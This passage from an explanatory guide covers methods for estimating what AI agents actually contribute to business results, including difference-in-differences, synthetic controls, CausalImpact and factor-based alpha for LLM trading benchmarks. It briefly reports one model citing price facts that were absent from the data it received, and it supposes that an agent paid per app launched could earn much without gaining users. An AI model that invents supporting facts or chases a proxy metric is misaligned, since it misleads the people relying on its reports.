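Keeping only results that pass the test can even increase the bias. Suppose the agent's shop is on a faster trend, but its last month before the start happens to be weak. The weak month hides the trend, so the test passes. The evaluator also measures the agent's improvement from that month, so the improvement looks bigger. In Roth's simulations, the bias in the first period after the start was up to about twice as large among results that had passed. The 12 papers he studied had all been published, though, and journals may favor papers whose tests were too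 weak to detect a difference in trends.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, drop the pass-or-fail test and ask how large the violation of parallel trends could plausibly be. One version assumes the violation after the start is no larger than the largest one before it. In the shop example, the agent's shop outgrew the others by $1,000 in month 2 and $2,000 in month 3. If the violation in month 4 was at most $2,000 in either direction, the contribution lies between $16,000 and $20,000. The violation would have to be nine times the earlier maximum for the contribution to be zero.

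Another version assumes that the earlier difference in trends continues, give or take an amount M. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog explains that a larger M allows a larger departure from the old path. If the gap was due to widen by another $2,000, give or take $1,000, the range is $15,000 to $17,000. This version seems the better choice for this shop because its lead had already been growing. Neither this range nor the previous one accounts for random variation yet.

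### Why do useless changes look significant?

Revenue is persistent, so a shop that has a good week will often have another the week after. A year of daily sales therefore contains far less evidence than 365 independent trials would, and standard errors that ignore this are too small.

In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan tested how often the method detects effects that don't exist. They took the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states and a starting year at random for an imaginary law, and estimated its effect. They repeated this at least 200 times. With a sound 5% test, about 5% of the runs should show a significant effect. Without any correction, 67.5% did, and allowing for shocks shared within a state and year only reduced this to 44%.

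Longer records made the problem worse. In a related set of simulations, the false-positive rate was 8% with five years of data, 20% with 11 years and 49% with 21 years. When the imaginary law instead switched on and off at random dates, the rate fell to 5%, which is one reason to use the switchback designs described earlier.

The simplest remedy that worked was to average each state's data into one figure for the period before the law and one for the period after, and to adjust for the small number of states. This performed well with as few as ten states. Allowing for any pattern of correlation within a state worked with 50 states but less well with few.

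Four shops are an even smaller sample. The changes in shops A, B and C varied widely, at $22,000, $14,000 and zero. If the agent's shop varies as much and such changes roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the $18,000 estimate is about $12,900, and the 95% interval runs from −$37,000 to +$73,000. The evaluator therefore can't rule out that the agent had no effect. Choosing better weights for the three comparison shops may improve the match, but the estimate would still depend on a single shop with an agent.

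### An assistant for customer-support workers

Larger deployments allow much firmer answers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on a GPT model suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore, so the study measured the effect of AI help rather than of an agent working on its own. The data cover 3 million chats from September 2019 to June 2021. The assistant was given to 1,636 of the workers, most of them in the fall and winter of 2020–21.

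Start dates varied largely for practical reasons. Each worker first needed a three-hour training session, only two people gave the training, and the company had bought a limited number of licenses. Managers also spread teammates across different sessions so that enough people were available to handle chats. Managers chose when each worker trained, which could have introduced some bias.

The main outcome was the number of customer problems resolved per hour. The estimated gain shrinks as the comparison improves:

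| Comparison | Extra problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Workers with the assistant against workers who never got it | 0.8 |
| Workers with the assistant against those due to get it | 0.5 |
| Difference-in-differences, allowing for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also allowing for each worker's usual level | 0.37 |
| Also allowing for each worker's experience | 0.30 |

The workers who got the assistant were already better, resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. New workers also improve quickly without the assistant, going from about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 over eight to ten months. The assistant therefore didn't cause much of the raw gain. The final estimate of its effect is 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% improvement, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 19%.

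In the event study, productivity jumped in the first month with the assistant and stayed higher through the end of the data. Estimators designed for staggered dates gave similar or larger effects. To account for the managers' choices, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also predicted each worker's start from the date the first person on the team got access, which raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.55. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size depends on the method more than the narrow interval suggests.

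There had also been a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, but the records no longer showed who was in its control group. Comparing the 22 identifiable workers who got the assistant with all their colleagues who hadn't gave a similar effect, but this comparison loses most of the benefit of randomization.

The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth did not improve. A version of Ashenfelter's dip could produce this pattern, because some people rank low only after a bad spell and then recover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill over three months to reduce the role of luck, and plotted the raw results for the bottom, middle and top thirds. All three rose, but luck alone should have made the top third fall. This is good evidence that the gains were not only a rebound, although workers' growing experience could have hidden a smaller rebound.

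### Sales, releases and users

Problems resolved per hour is only an indirect measure of revenue. *AI Copilots in Real Estate* (Cong, Hui and Zhou, 2025) measures outcomes closer to revenue for an AI assistant on China's largest platform for resale homes. It uses difference-in-differences across 18 cities, based on how exposed each part of the market was to the tool, and a field experiment with neighborhoods in one city. Homes sold faster and at higher prices. The experiment doesn't need parallel trends, and the wider comparison shows whether the result is peculiar to one city. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of sellers without the tool, which neither a faster sale nor a higher price would reveal.

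Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to trace the effect of AI coding tools from the code to its users. Comparison developers were hard to find because many who seemed not to use AI probably used it privately. So they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They also required the match to be active on the adoption date, because people tend to install a tool when they are busy. Without that requirement, this reverse of Ashenfelter's dip would make almost any tool look useful.

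With all three generations of tools, developers saved 180% more code changes but published only 30% more releases. Comparing with the previous year removes seasonal effects, but not other changes between the two years. If developers would have released more software in 2026 anyway, the estimate includes that drift. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in earlier trends and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a placebo. These checks help, but they can't rule out every change in the industry.

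They then looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how AI affected usage, which might otherwise have fallen. It does suggest that an agent paid by the number of apps it launches could earn a great deal without attracting more users.

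## How does a synthetic control work when only one business has the agent?

Difference-in-differences gave shops A, B and C equal weight, although C's revenue barely moved while the agent's shop was growing. A synthetic control instead chooses the weights so that the weighted average of the comparison shops follows the agent's shop as closely as possible in the pre-period, the period before the agent started. The evaluator then uses the average with those same weights as the counterfactual. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the idea in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy, which they compared with a weighted average of two other Spanish regions.

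### Choosing the mix

The comparison units available for the mix form the donor pool. Write Y₁ₜ for the revenue of the agent's shop in month t, Yⱼₜ for the revenue of donor j, and T₀ for the last month before the agent. In the simplest version, the evaluator chooses the weights wⱼ that minimize

Σ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)², summed over months 1 to T₀

subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The estimated contribution in any later month is Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, also match on other traits that predict the outcome, and give better predictors more importance.

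For the invented shop, the best mix is half of A and half of B. Revenues are in thousands of dollars.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shop | 90 | 94 | 100 | 130 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 90 | 94 | 100 | 118 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | +12 |

The synthetic control estimate of the agent's contribution is $12,000, compared with $30,000 from the before-after comparison and $18,000 from difference-in-differences. It is the lowest because it leaves out C, the shop that didn't grow, so more of the increase in the agent's month counts as drift.

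Ordinary regression can also combine comparison shops, but it may give some of them negative weights and so predict revenues far outside anything the shops have recorded. A synthetic control uses weights between zero and one that add up to one, so its counterfactual always lies within the range of the shops' revenues. Usually only a few shops get any weight, so someone who knows the trade can judge whether the mix makes sense.

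The weights also don't depend on anything that happens after the agent starts. Researchers can therefore publish them before any results are in, as Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls*.

### Why a long match is evidence

The model behind difference-in-differences has a fixed level for each shop and an effect of each month that is the same for every shop. Abadie and colleagues let the same events affect shops differently. Leaving out the measured traits, their model is

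Yᵢₜ(0) = φₜ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here φₜ is the shared effect of month t and εᵢₜ is chance. The new term is λₜμᵢ, where μᵢ is an unmeasured trait of shop i, such as how much it depends on tourists, and λₜ is how much that trait matters in month t. If λₜ never changed, λμᵢ would be the shop's usual level, and the model would be the same as the earlier one.

Because the weights sum to one, φₜ cancels out when we subtract the mix from the agent's shop:

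Y₁ₜ(0) − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ = λₜ(μ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ) + (ε₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼεⱼₜ)

The first term is zero if the mix depends on tourists exactly as much as the agent's shop does. Nobody can check that directly, but a mix that depends too much on tourists would earn too much in August and too little in February. It could match the agent's shop only if chance cancelled the error month after month, which could easily happen for three months but is very unlikely for 36.

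Abadie and colleagues prove that the possible bias shrinks as the pre-period gets longer relative to the size of the chance shocks, provided the mix fits well. A long record doesn't make up for a bad fit, and it also has to include times when the trait mattered, since a mix matched only in winter may be quite wrong about August. Very old data can mislead if the shop has changed since, for example by moving most of its sales online.

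### How fragile is the $12,000?

The exact fit proves little, because only month 1 tests the mix. Two weights are free to vary (the third is whatever remains), and the figures for months 2 and 3 are enough to fix both.

Suppose $4,000 of the month 3 revenue at the shop with the agent came from one lucky order. Without it, the shop's record is $90,000, $94,000 and $96,000, and the best mix becomes about 30% A, 55% B and 15% C. This mix still fits every month to within $1,400, but it predicts only $111,000 for month 4. Removing one order from the pre-period therefore raises the agent's estimated contribution from $12,000 to $19,000.

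Another quick check is to leave out one donor at a time. Without B, the estimate is $18,000, and without A it is $25,000, although both mixes fit the earlier months worse. With dozens of shops in the pool and only three months to match, many different mixes would fit perfectly but disagree about month 4. Abadie recommends restricting the pool to units that resemble the treated one and, when the pre-period is short, also matching on other strong predictors of the outcome. For a shop, these might be its product range, prices and share of returning customers.

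With a longer record, the evaluator can backdate the agent's start. Abadie illustrates this with a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West German income per person. When the researchers backdated reunification to 1980, the synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one until around 1990, when the gap opened. An evaluator with three years of shop data from before the agent started could fit the weights on the first two years and check whether the gap stays near zero in the third.

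*Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) compared common synthetic control programs on simulated data and found that their estimates can differ substantially, especially when the treated unit isn't much like the donors. An evaluator should at least name the program and its settings, and preferably try a second program.

### Pretending that other shops had the agent

Ordinary standard errors are of little use with a single treated shop, so Abadie and colleagues use placebos. They pretend each donor in turn was treated, build a synthetic control for it from all the others, and see how large a gap appears without any treatment to cause it.

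Some units are hard to match even before the start date, and a big gap afterwards means little for them. The ranking therefore uses a ratio for each unit: the typical size of the gap after the start divided by its typical size before. "Typical size" is the square root of the average squared gap. The p-value is

p = (number of units with a ratio at least as large as the treated unit's) / (number of donors + 1)

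For the four shops, in thousands of dollars:

| Shop treated as having the agent | Best mix of the others | Typical gap, months 1–3 | Gap in month 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shop | 50% A, 50% B | 0 | +12.0 | Infinite |
| A | 59% agent's shop, 41% C | 5.6 | +10.5 | 1.9 |
| B | Agent's shop only | 15.2 | −6.0 | 0.4 |
| C | A only | 20.8 | −51.0 | 2.4 |

The agent's shop ranks first of the four, so p is 1/4. With three comparison shops, p can't be any smaller, however much the agent earned. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 comparison shops.

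Ranking by the month-4 gap alone would put C far ahead of the agent's shop, but C's gap arises because no mix resembles C. The infinite ratio, however, comes from an exact fit to three months, and we have just seen that such a fit is fragile.

If the shop that got the agent had been chosen at random, the p-value would be the chance of ranking this high when the agent has no effect. Owners rarely choose at random, so the ranking normally shows only whether the gap is unusual among similar shops.

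### Cigarettes in California

The standard example of the method is Abadie and colleagues' study of Proposition 99, a tobacco program that California's voters approved in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. California's cigarette sales were already falling faster than the rest of the country's before the program began, so neither a before-after comparison nor a comparison with the national average would isolate its effect.

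The data cover 1970 to 2000, with 19 years before the program took effect. Abadie and colleagues removed four states that started their own large tobacco programs, seven that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. This left a donor pool of 38 states. They matched on cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988, cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people.

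Five states received weight: Utah (33.4%), Nevada (23.4%), Montana (19.9%), Colorado (16.4%) and Connecticut (6.9%). Cigarette sales in 1988 were 91.6 packs per person in this synthetic California, 90.1 in the real one, and 114.2 on average in the 38 states.

After 1988, California's annual cigarette sales fell below the synthetic state's, and by 2000 the gap was about 26 packs per person. Over the 12 years, the reduction averaged almost 20 packs per person, or about 25%. *Synthetic Control* (2026) recalculated the weights with an exact method and got almost the same effect.

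Abadie and colleagues ranked the placebos using squared gaps without taking the root, which doesn't change the order. California's average squared gap was about 130 times as large after the program as before it. None of the 38 other states had such a high ratio, so the p-value is 1/39, or 0.026. The ratio is needed because of states like New Hampshire, which had the highest sales in the pool every year before the program. No average of other states could match it, so its squared gap before 1989 was over a thousand times California's.

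The choice of donors also affected the estimate. An earlier regression study, which used the rest of the country for comparison, estimated a reduction of about 14 packs in 1997, while the synthetic control estimate was 24. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts, which had their own tobacco programs by then. Comparison shops whose owners quietly use AI agents cause the same problem.

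### One long series and no similar shops

Owners of rival shops seldom share their accounts. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, offer a method that can do without them. They worked at Google, which released it as the free CausalImpact software. It predicts the treated series from its own past and from any other series that moved with it:

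revenueₜ = trendₜ + seasonₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + βⱼxⱼₜ + chanceₜ

The trend can drift and change slope, and the seasonal pattern can be weekly or yearly. The x's are the control series, which might be sales in other cities or the number of web searches for gifts. Their coefficients don't have to be positive or sum to one, so a control can be on a different scale or even move in the opposite direction. The starting assumption is that most controls are irrelevant, and the model averages over many possible selections of them. It produces a range of probable counterfactuals, which usually widens with time after the start date.

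Brodersen and colleagues checked the method on a six-week advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random. They combined the 95 areas into a single region.

| Method | Extra clicks | Increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the experiment | 84,700 | – | 19% to 22% |
| Time-series model, with the other areas as controls | 88,400 | 22% | 13% to 30% |
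| Time-series model, with only industry searches as controls | 85,900 | 21% | 12% to 30% |

The model estimated a 2% increase in the areas without the campaign, with an interval from −6% to 10%, which is consistent with no effect.

Brodersen and colleagues conclude that their approach effectively made the experiment unnecessary, but one campaign is weak evidence for that. The treated areas were chosen by lottery, so they weren't special, whereas an owner may hire an agent after a bad month or just before a planned expansion, and her plans wouldn't show up in any control series. The campaign's effect was also large. In their simulations, the model usually detected a 25% improvement but missed a 1% improvement about 90% of the time. It also became much less accurate when the relationship between the market and its controls started to change faster partway through.

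For an agent running one shop with years of daily sales, this is probably the most practical choice. Search data are public, and one small shop is unlikely to change how often people search for gifts. A synthetic control is easier to inspect, and it is the better choice when enough similar businesses have known revenues.

### Matching the trend instead of the level

An average can't be larger than its largest member, so a synthetic control fails for a shop that outsells every donor. Suppose the agent's shop had taken in $100,000 more each month, for monthly totals of $190,000, $194,000, $200,000 and $230,000. The closest mix would be B alone, which took in $124,000 in month 4, so the estimate of the agent's contribution would be $106,000. Nearly all of that comes from the shop's size. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is this poor.

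Converting revenues to growth rates may help. Another solution is synthetic difference-in-differences, by Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*. It has three steps:

1. Choose donor weights that make the mix run parallel to the treated unit before the start, at any constant distance. A penalty spreads the weights over more donors.
2. Choose weights for the earlier periods, favoring those that best predict the donors' later results.
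3. Run difference-in-differences with both sets of weights.

The estimate is the change in the agent's shop minus the weighted average of the donors' changes. Each change is measured from the weighted average of that shop's earlier months. In the larger shop's case, the average of A and B stays exactly $100,000 below it for three months, and the estimate is again $12,000, ignoring the penalty.

The period weights are useful for seasonal businesses. If the agent runs a gift shop in December, last December is probably a better guide to the donors' sales than last July, and the method can give it more weight. Ordinary difference-in-differences weights every earlier month equally.

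Arkhangelsky and colleagues applied three methods to the California data, and got quite different answers for the average effect over the 12 years:

| Method | Change in packs per person per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

They argue that when the last figure differs from the synthetic control's, the last figure is often more credible. If so, the synthetic control method's best-known result was almost 50% too large, and the more credible estimate is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. All three estimates show that the program reduced smoking, but an evaluator who gets a similar spread for an agent should report all three figures.

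The newer method is the better choice when several shops have agents, or when the agent's shop differs from the donors in size but moves with them. It still assumes that the gap between them would have stayed constant without the agent. That gap would change if large shops grow by more dollars than small ones in a good season.

### Has anyone used this to evaluate AI?

A search found no agent benchmarks that use a synthetic control. Evaluators have little need for one in a simulated market, because they can run the baseline in the same simulation, as Pan and colleagues did with their expert strategies. Some studies of AI in real organizations use synthetic controls or related methods.

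The most detailed example is *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026), which describes a system that set seat-upgrade prices at a major airline in 2023. The system applied rules learned from past bookings and was not a language-model agent. For legal and ethical reasons, the airline ruled out randomly showing different prices to similar customers. Switching the system on and off wouldn't have worked either, because people book weeks ahead.

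The system ran in 12 markets, and another 30 served as the donor pool. The researchers fitted the weights to nine weeks of upgrade revenue per booking and followed the markets for 17 more weeks. Revenue per booking averaged 6.9% above the synthetic control. A plain average of the 30 markets would have made the gain look larger.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The study reports gains of 0.5% for the first six weeks and 8.9% for the other eleven, which average 5.9%, not 6.9%. Nine weeks is also a short record for choosing among 30 donors. The AI markets ranked first of 31 in the placebo ranking, for a p-value of 0.032, but their ratio was 11.0 and the runner-up's was 10.4. Swapping these two would have raised the p-value to 0.065. A gain still seems more likely than not, since the third-highest ratio was only 3.2.

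*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) applied CausalImpact to Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026. The outcome was the number of code changes merged per engineer per day. For controls, the study split engineers who had never used either tool into ten random groups and averaged each group's output. These averages reflect the effects of weekends, holidays and company deadlines well. But random groups from one population will have much the same trend, so no combination of them can match the trend of engineers who were already speeding up before they tried the tools.

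*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a synthetic control to check a difference-in-differences result about an AI writing tool. Its donors were English-language petitions from Australia, India and New Zealand. With the tool, petitions became longer and their vocabulary more varied than the donor mix predicted, but their outcome measures were lower. As in the invented shop example, there are only three donors, so a placebo ranking could not give a p-value below one in four.

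### What if the agent founded the company?

All these methods need a pre-period. An established shop has one, but a company that an agent started has no revenue from before the agent. Filling in zeros for the missing months doesn't help, because every other company that didn't exist yet also had zero revenue. Any mix of those companies would fit perfectly, so the weights could be anything.

The nearest substitute is a group of similar new companies. The evaluator could collect shops that opened in the same month, on the same platform and with the same starting money, and compare their first-year results with the agent's. This method matches companies on a few recorded traits instead of a long shared history, so hidden differences between founders remain.

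The comparison group has to include the businesses that failed. Suppose 40 people opened shops in the same month as the agent. After three months, 12 have closed without earning anything, and the other 28 have earned $10,000 each on average, so the average for all 40 is $7,000. The agent's shop has earned $9,000. That is $2,000 more than the average for all 40 but $1,000 less than the average for the survivors, which are the only ones an evaluator would find by browsing the platform later.

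To credit an agent for choosing what to sell, the evaluator should compare it with founders who had the same freedom to choose, not only with shops that sell the same product.

A randomized launch is better than a synthetic control when someone can pay for it. An investor could set up 40 identical accounts with equal budgets and randomly assign 20 to the agent and 20 to human founders or a fixed script. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so the investor wouldn't need a pre-period. Some tests with real businesses start several agents on the same day with the same money. That is a fair comparison between the agents, but it doesn't show how a person or a script would have done.

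Once the company has a year or two of sales, the evaluator can use an ordinary synthetic control to measure the effect of replacing the old model with a new one or with a human manager. The estimate would not cover the original agent's work in founding the company. Abadie and colleagues show that even one earlier period can be enough in the special case where next month's revenue depends only on this month's revenue, traits the evaluator has recorded, and chance.

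## Do trading agents beat the market once its movement is removed?

Trading offers the clearest evidence of what remains of an agent's results once market drift is removed. An evaluator has to estimate what would have been earned without the agent, and much of that estimate is public for an agent that trades shares, unlike for one that runs a shop. Index providers publish daily returns for the whole stock market and for groups such as growth stocks and small companies. Anyone could have earned nearly the same returns by buying index funds, and a single agent usually trades too little to affect them.

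The evaluator still has to work out how exposed the agent was to the market, since a portfolio that is partly in cash rises and falls less than the market.

### Exposure and alpha

A factor regression estimates the agent's share of each movement from its daily returns. With two factors, the market and growth stocks, the equation is

rₜ = α + βmₜ + γgₜ + εₜ

Here rₜ is the agent's return on day t and mₜ is the market's, both after subtracting what cash earned that day. gₜ is the return of growth stocks minus the market's, and εₜ is random variation. The regression finds the values of α, β and γ that best fit all the days. β and γ are the agent's exposures. If β is 0.6, the portfolio tends to rise 0.6% when the market rises 1%. α, or alpha, is the part of the average return that the exposures don't explain.

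Investors used such models long before language models existed. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) cites, as an example, the three-factor model that Fama and French published in 1993.

Suppose an agent earns 15% over cash in a year when the market earns 20% over cash and growth stocks beat the market by 10%. Its exposures are 0.6 to the market and 0.2 to growth. Ignoring compounding,

15 = 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + alpha = 14 + alpha

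so 14 points are drift and alpha is 1 point. An investor could have earned the 14 points by mixing cash and index funds in the right proportions, without an opinion on any company. That passive mix is the baseline behind every alpha.

Subtracting the index gives a very different result, 15 − 20 = −5. We can split this figure too:

−5 = 1 (alpha) + 2 (growth stocks) − 8 (holding less of the market)

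The last part is (0.6 − 1) × 20. If the market had lost 20% and nothing else had changed, the agent would have lost 9% and beaten the index by 11 points, but its alpha would still have been 1. Subtracting the index therefore makes a cautious agent look worse when the market rises and better when it falls. The −5 still matters to a client who would otherwise have put everything in an index fund, because she is 5 points worse off, but it combines the effects of the agent's stock choices and its decision to hold cash.

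The regression assumes that the exposures stay the same all year. If the agent moves in and out of the market, β is only an average, and some of the gain or loss from those moves can end up in alpha. An evaluator who knows the agent's holdings can avoid this by recalculating its exposures each day.

### Ten models and 300 Chinese stocks

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, took the daily approach in their benchmark, *KTD-FIN*. Ten models from ten companies traded the stocks in the CSI300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 1, 2024 to April 10, 2026. Each model started with 1 million yuan, paid trading costs and could not bet on falling prices. The models were given prices and trading volumes but no news.

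A model trained in 2025 may have read how Chinese stocks did in 2024, so the benchmark replaces company names with codes such as "asset_0006", and dates with day numbers, in everything the model sees. To test the disguise, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 disguised samples. No model named the right company on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time. No model got both the company and the date right in more than 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the company and a margin of seven trading days on the date.

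Replacing stock names with codes changed how Step-3.5-Flash traded. Without any prices, the model bought shares and lost 0.16% when it got a list of real names, but kept its money in cash when it got only codes. In runs with both prices and real names, it cited facts that were not in the data it had received. It called the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and justified another purchase with a price jump on October 18.

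To separate drift from alpha, Zhu and colleagues ran a regression across all the stocks for each trading day:

rᵢ = f + Σₖ xᵢₖλₖ + εᵢ

Here rᵢ is the return of stock i on that day, and f is the return common to all the stocks. xᵢₖ is the stock's score on style k, calculated from earlier data. The nine styles include momentum (how much the stock has risen lately) and volatility. λₖ is that day's return per unit of score on style k, and εᵢ is the part of the stock's return that the other terms don't explain. Weighting these terms by the agent's holdings splits the agent's return into a common part, a style part and selection alpha.

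Suppose that on one day the common return is 1% and each unit of momentum score adds 0.5%. A stock with a momentum score of 2 should then earn 2%, and one with a score of 0 should earn 1%. The stocks actually earn 2.3% and 0.6%. An agent with half its money in each earns 1.45%, of which 1% is common, 0.5% is style and −0.05% is selection alpha. The agent beat the common return, but its two stocks together earned slightly less than expected for their momentum scores.

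The table gives the results in percent. The first column comes from the leaderboard, which reports each model's median run. The other columns are averages over each model's runs.

| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection alpha | Sum of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | +53.3 |
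| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | +48.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | +33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | +23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | +18.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | +5.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and its +0.2% over more than two years is negligible. All ten gained from their style, mainly by holding volatile stocks that had recently risen, but nine lost some of that gain by picking the wrong stocks within the style. Zhu and colleagues also ran 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on older prices, of which 14 beat the index. The best returned 86.6%, slightly more than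 Qwen3.6-Plus. Zhu and colleagues don't report these models' alphas, so their returns may have owed as much to drift as the agents' did.

Zhu and colleagues stress that ranking by alpha gives a very different order from ranking by return, and GPT-5.5 falls from second place to sixth. Most of that fall has nothing to do with drift, because GPT-5.5's three parts add up to only 36.9%, which already puts it fifth. That sum is 24 points below its leaderboard return. The leaderboard compounds daily returns and the attribution seems to add them up, but this explains only about 6 points of the gap. A poor run that lowered the average without affecting the median could explain the rest. No model moves more than two places between a ranking by the last column and a ranking by alpha. Removing the drift changed the conclusion about whether these models can pick stocks much more than it changed their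 order.

Another weakness is that the formula, as printed, gives every portfolio the full common return, which is right only for an agent that has invested all its money. Suppose every stock rises 2% on a day when half of the agent's money is in cash. The portfolio earns 1%, so subtracting a common return of 2% would leave −1%, which would count as bad selection even though the agent picked no bad stock. The common return ranges from 29.5% to 42.5% among models that traded over the same period, so Zhu and colleagues probably scaled it by the share invested. They don't explain how, and an error of a few percentage points would be enough to reorder the top three.

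Trading costs may matter more. The four models with the worst alphas also traded the most, at 73 to 101 times the value of their portfolios each year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. At the simulator's average charge of 0.1% per trade, Gemini 3.1 Pro's trading would have cost it about 22 percentage points over the period. If the attribution counts costs as negative alpha, which seems likely, they explain over half of the model's −38.5% alpha. That loss is real, but it comes from trading too often rather than from misjudging companies.

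### Ninety-one runs in three American markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests agents on a benchmark called *rta-bench-1*, which replays most of 2026, when American stocks rose; 2022, when they fell slowly; and 2020, when they crashed and recovered. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it sees prices, indicators and recent headlines, and its orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included. Six models completed 91 runs in total, some with real names and dates and some with disguised ones.

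These are the average returns from the disguised runs, in percent:

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
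| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |

The agents held a lot of cash, which is a simpler explanation than skill for why every model looks bad in 2026 and good in 2022 once the index is subtracted. On average, they had 57% of their money in stocks in 2026 and 44% in 2022, so they missed part of the 2026 rally and part of the 2022 decline. Most also held less in growth stocks, which helped them in 2022, when those stocks fell furthest.

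Wang regressed each run's daily returns on four factors: the market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum. None of the 91 alphas differed significantly from zero. A single year of one agent's returns is too noisy to reveal a modest alpha, so the average over all runs is a better test. That average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. If the agents had any skill at picking stocks, it was too small to cover their trading costs.

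Exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. This share is calculated from the absolute size of each part, so losses count the same as gains. For example, if exposures earned 7 points and alpha lost 2, exposures would account for 7/(7+2), or 78%.

The agents' caution hurt their returns in the crash of 2020, when they sold during the fall and bought back late. At the market's peak on February 19, they had 69% of their money in stocks on average. At its low on March 23, they had 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, only 42%. The S&P 500 fund ended the year up 17.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent that did better.

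Wang also reports that a trend-following rule made more money than every agent. The rule buys and sells when a stock's recent average price crosses a longer-run average, and needs no language model. It beat every agent in 2020 and 2026, but in 2022 it lost 5.9%, while five of the six models lost less on average. Compounded over the three periods, the rule gained 87%, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models. But Wang gives the rule's return without its alpha, so much of its lead may come from momentum, which is one of the factors.

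The choice of stocks inflates all of these returns. The 56 companies are among the largest in America today, so nobody could have drawn up the same list in early 2020. Holding them in equal amounts that year earned 40.1%, more than twice the index return. An agent picking at random from this list would have looked skilled against the S&P 500.

### Would a random stock have done as well?

A regression reduces a year of trading to one alpha, but an agent makes many separate decisions in a year. The 91 runs contained 9,101 purchases and sales. Wang tested these decisions by replacing the stock in each one with a random stock from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how the agent would have done if it had picked stocks at random within the same sectors.

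Suppose an agent buys a bank stock on Monday and the stock beats the index by 2% over the next week. If the average bank stock beat the index by 3%, most of the random versions will score higher than the agent. The test therefore gives no credit for owning a bank stock in a good week for banks, and unlike the regression, it doesn't require an estimate of exposure.

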